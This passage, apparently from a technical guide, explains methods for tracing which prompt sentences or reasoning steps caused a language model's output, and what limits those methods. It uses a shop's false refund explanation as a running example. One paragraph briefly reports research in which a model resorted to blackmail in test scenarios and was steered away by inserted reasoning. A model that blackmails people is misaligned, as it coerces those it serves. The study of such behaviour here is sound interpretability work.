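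Language models that read the solutions were poor at identifying the consequential steps. The best one scored about one-ninth of the highest score possible given the measurement noise. Training a model for the task helped a lot with wrong answers but much less with right ones. The solutions came from small models working on math, so the figures may not apply to a large commercial model, but they are a reason not to mark a "key step" in a trace just because it reads like one.

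Du and colleagues also criticize the measure in *Thought Anchors* because it shows how far a sentence shifted the range of answers but not whether the sentence moved the model toward the answer it gave. Under their own measure, even a logically necessary calculation counts as having no effect if the model would have reached the answer from that point anyway. They don't consider this a flaw, because such a step adds no new information about which answer the model will give.

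*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) suggests that some apparent turning points aren't real. It cites evidence that much of the change from one token to the next in such tests is sampling noise. It also tested whether continuing from any point in a solution did better than starting over with the same total computation, and found such a point in only 1 of 178 cases.

A successor to this method uses less compute because it doesn't generate new text. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove one sentence at a time from the prompt or the reasoning and recalculate the probability of every later sentence in the record. This takes one pass through the model per removed sentence, or about 164 passes for a 20-sentence prompt and a 144-sentence solution. On one set of math problems, the resulting scores predicted the model's behaviour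 up to 15% to 30% better than a comparable method from *Thought Anchors*. However, they only show how likely the recorded text would have been after the change, not what the model would have written instead.

The measured links may also differ from the ones a reader sees. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the scores from the *Thought Anchors* method with the logical relations in the text, such as one step drawing a conclusion from another. The scores predicted these relations no better than assuming that each step depends on the steps closest to it.

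### What can spoil a replay

If the model is no longer available, as Siddharth and colleagues found with theirs, the shop can test only a substitute, which may never make the same mistake. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up context attribution partly by using smaller stand-in models, and it found that smaller stand-ins gave less faithful results. When a provider announces a retirement date, the shop should run the replays for its open complaints before that date.

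Missing text is just as serious. If the shop rebuilds a prompt from its template and today's version of the returns page, the rebuilt prompt may lack the sentence that caused the reply. The unchanged replays might still produce the false reason, but with a different cause.

Replaying only the third model call needs no tools, since its input already contains the results of the lookup and the retrieval. Replaying the whole request is harder, because the shop can't let a test issue real refunds, and the order record or the document store may have changed. The shop therefore has to simulate the tools with their recorded results. If the model does something new in a replay, such as looking up a different order, the trace contains no result to return, and the shop has to invent one or stop the run. Replays also create spans, which the shop needs to mark so that nobody mistakes a test for a customer's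 request. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool uses a similar mark, `fault.injected`, on a span when it has altered that step.

An unnatural alteration can also make a real cause look unimportant. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences into the reasoning that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or copied from other contexts had little effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced at that point had a much larger effect, and some kinds stopped blackmail completely. In the refund case, the model often sees three documents and might react to getting only two, so the manager could replace the page with the next document in the search results instead of just removing it.

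An output can have redundant causes. If two of the three documents mention the 30-day window, removing either one alone may not change the output, but removing both would. ContextCite can detect this better than removing one sentence at a time, because its random selections sometimes leave out both mentions.

Causes can also depend on each other. Suppose the first test used the vague notice of the block, and the manager repeats it with a notice that states the €300 limit. If the false reason then appears in 4 of 200 replays with the page and 3 of 200 without it, the page matters only when the notice doesn't give the true reason. Both the page and the vague notice caused the false reply, and no experiment can determine how much each contributed. But the result suggests that changing the notice is a better fix than removing the page, which customers need.

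Testing many inputs produces false alarms. If the manager tests 20 irrelevant sentences with 95% intervals, she should expect one of them to look influential by chance, so she should repeat any surprising result with new replays. The number of replays rises with every input, step and model tested. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested hints placed in the reasoning of three models, using 50 questions, three conditions and 100 replies for each combination, or 45,000 replies.

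### What access to the model's weights adds

The weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. An operator that has them can keep the exact model for as long as it keeps its traces, and can use the slower routines that give identical results. It can also read off the probability of any text directly. The tests need different levels of access:

| Test | What it alters | What it needs | Work for one case |
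|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of a call | One part of the input | The stored call, and a model that still runs | 400 replies in the refund case |
| ContextCite | Random selections of sentences in the context | The probability of a given text | 32 to 256 passes |
| Resampling in *Thought Anchors* | One sentence of the reasoning | Raw reasoning, and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it | About 14,400 continuations for an average solution |
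| Method of Wei and colleagues | Each sentence of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer | The probability of a given text | One pass per sentence |
| Attention suppression | The model's access to one sentence | The weights | One pass per sentence |

A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it writes the next one. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the probabilities of the later tokens changed. This shows the direct link between two sentences, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through sentences in between. The average correlation between the two measures was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. The researchers caution that sentences are never blocked in normal use, so a model may behave unusually when one is.

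Looking at where the attention goes takes less compute but is less reliable. In the ContextCite experiments, attention scores did nearly as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but quite poorly with Phi-3-mini. One likely reason, shown in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), is that some parts of the attention mechanism focus heavily on seemingly unrelated text. The paper's method therefore uses the effects of actual removals to learn how to turn attention into scores. An operator who has the weights could also apply the Jacobian lens to the stored prompt.
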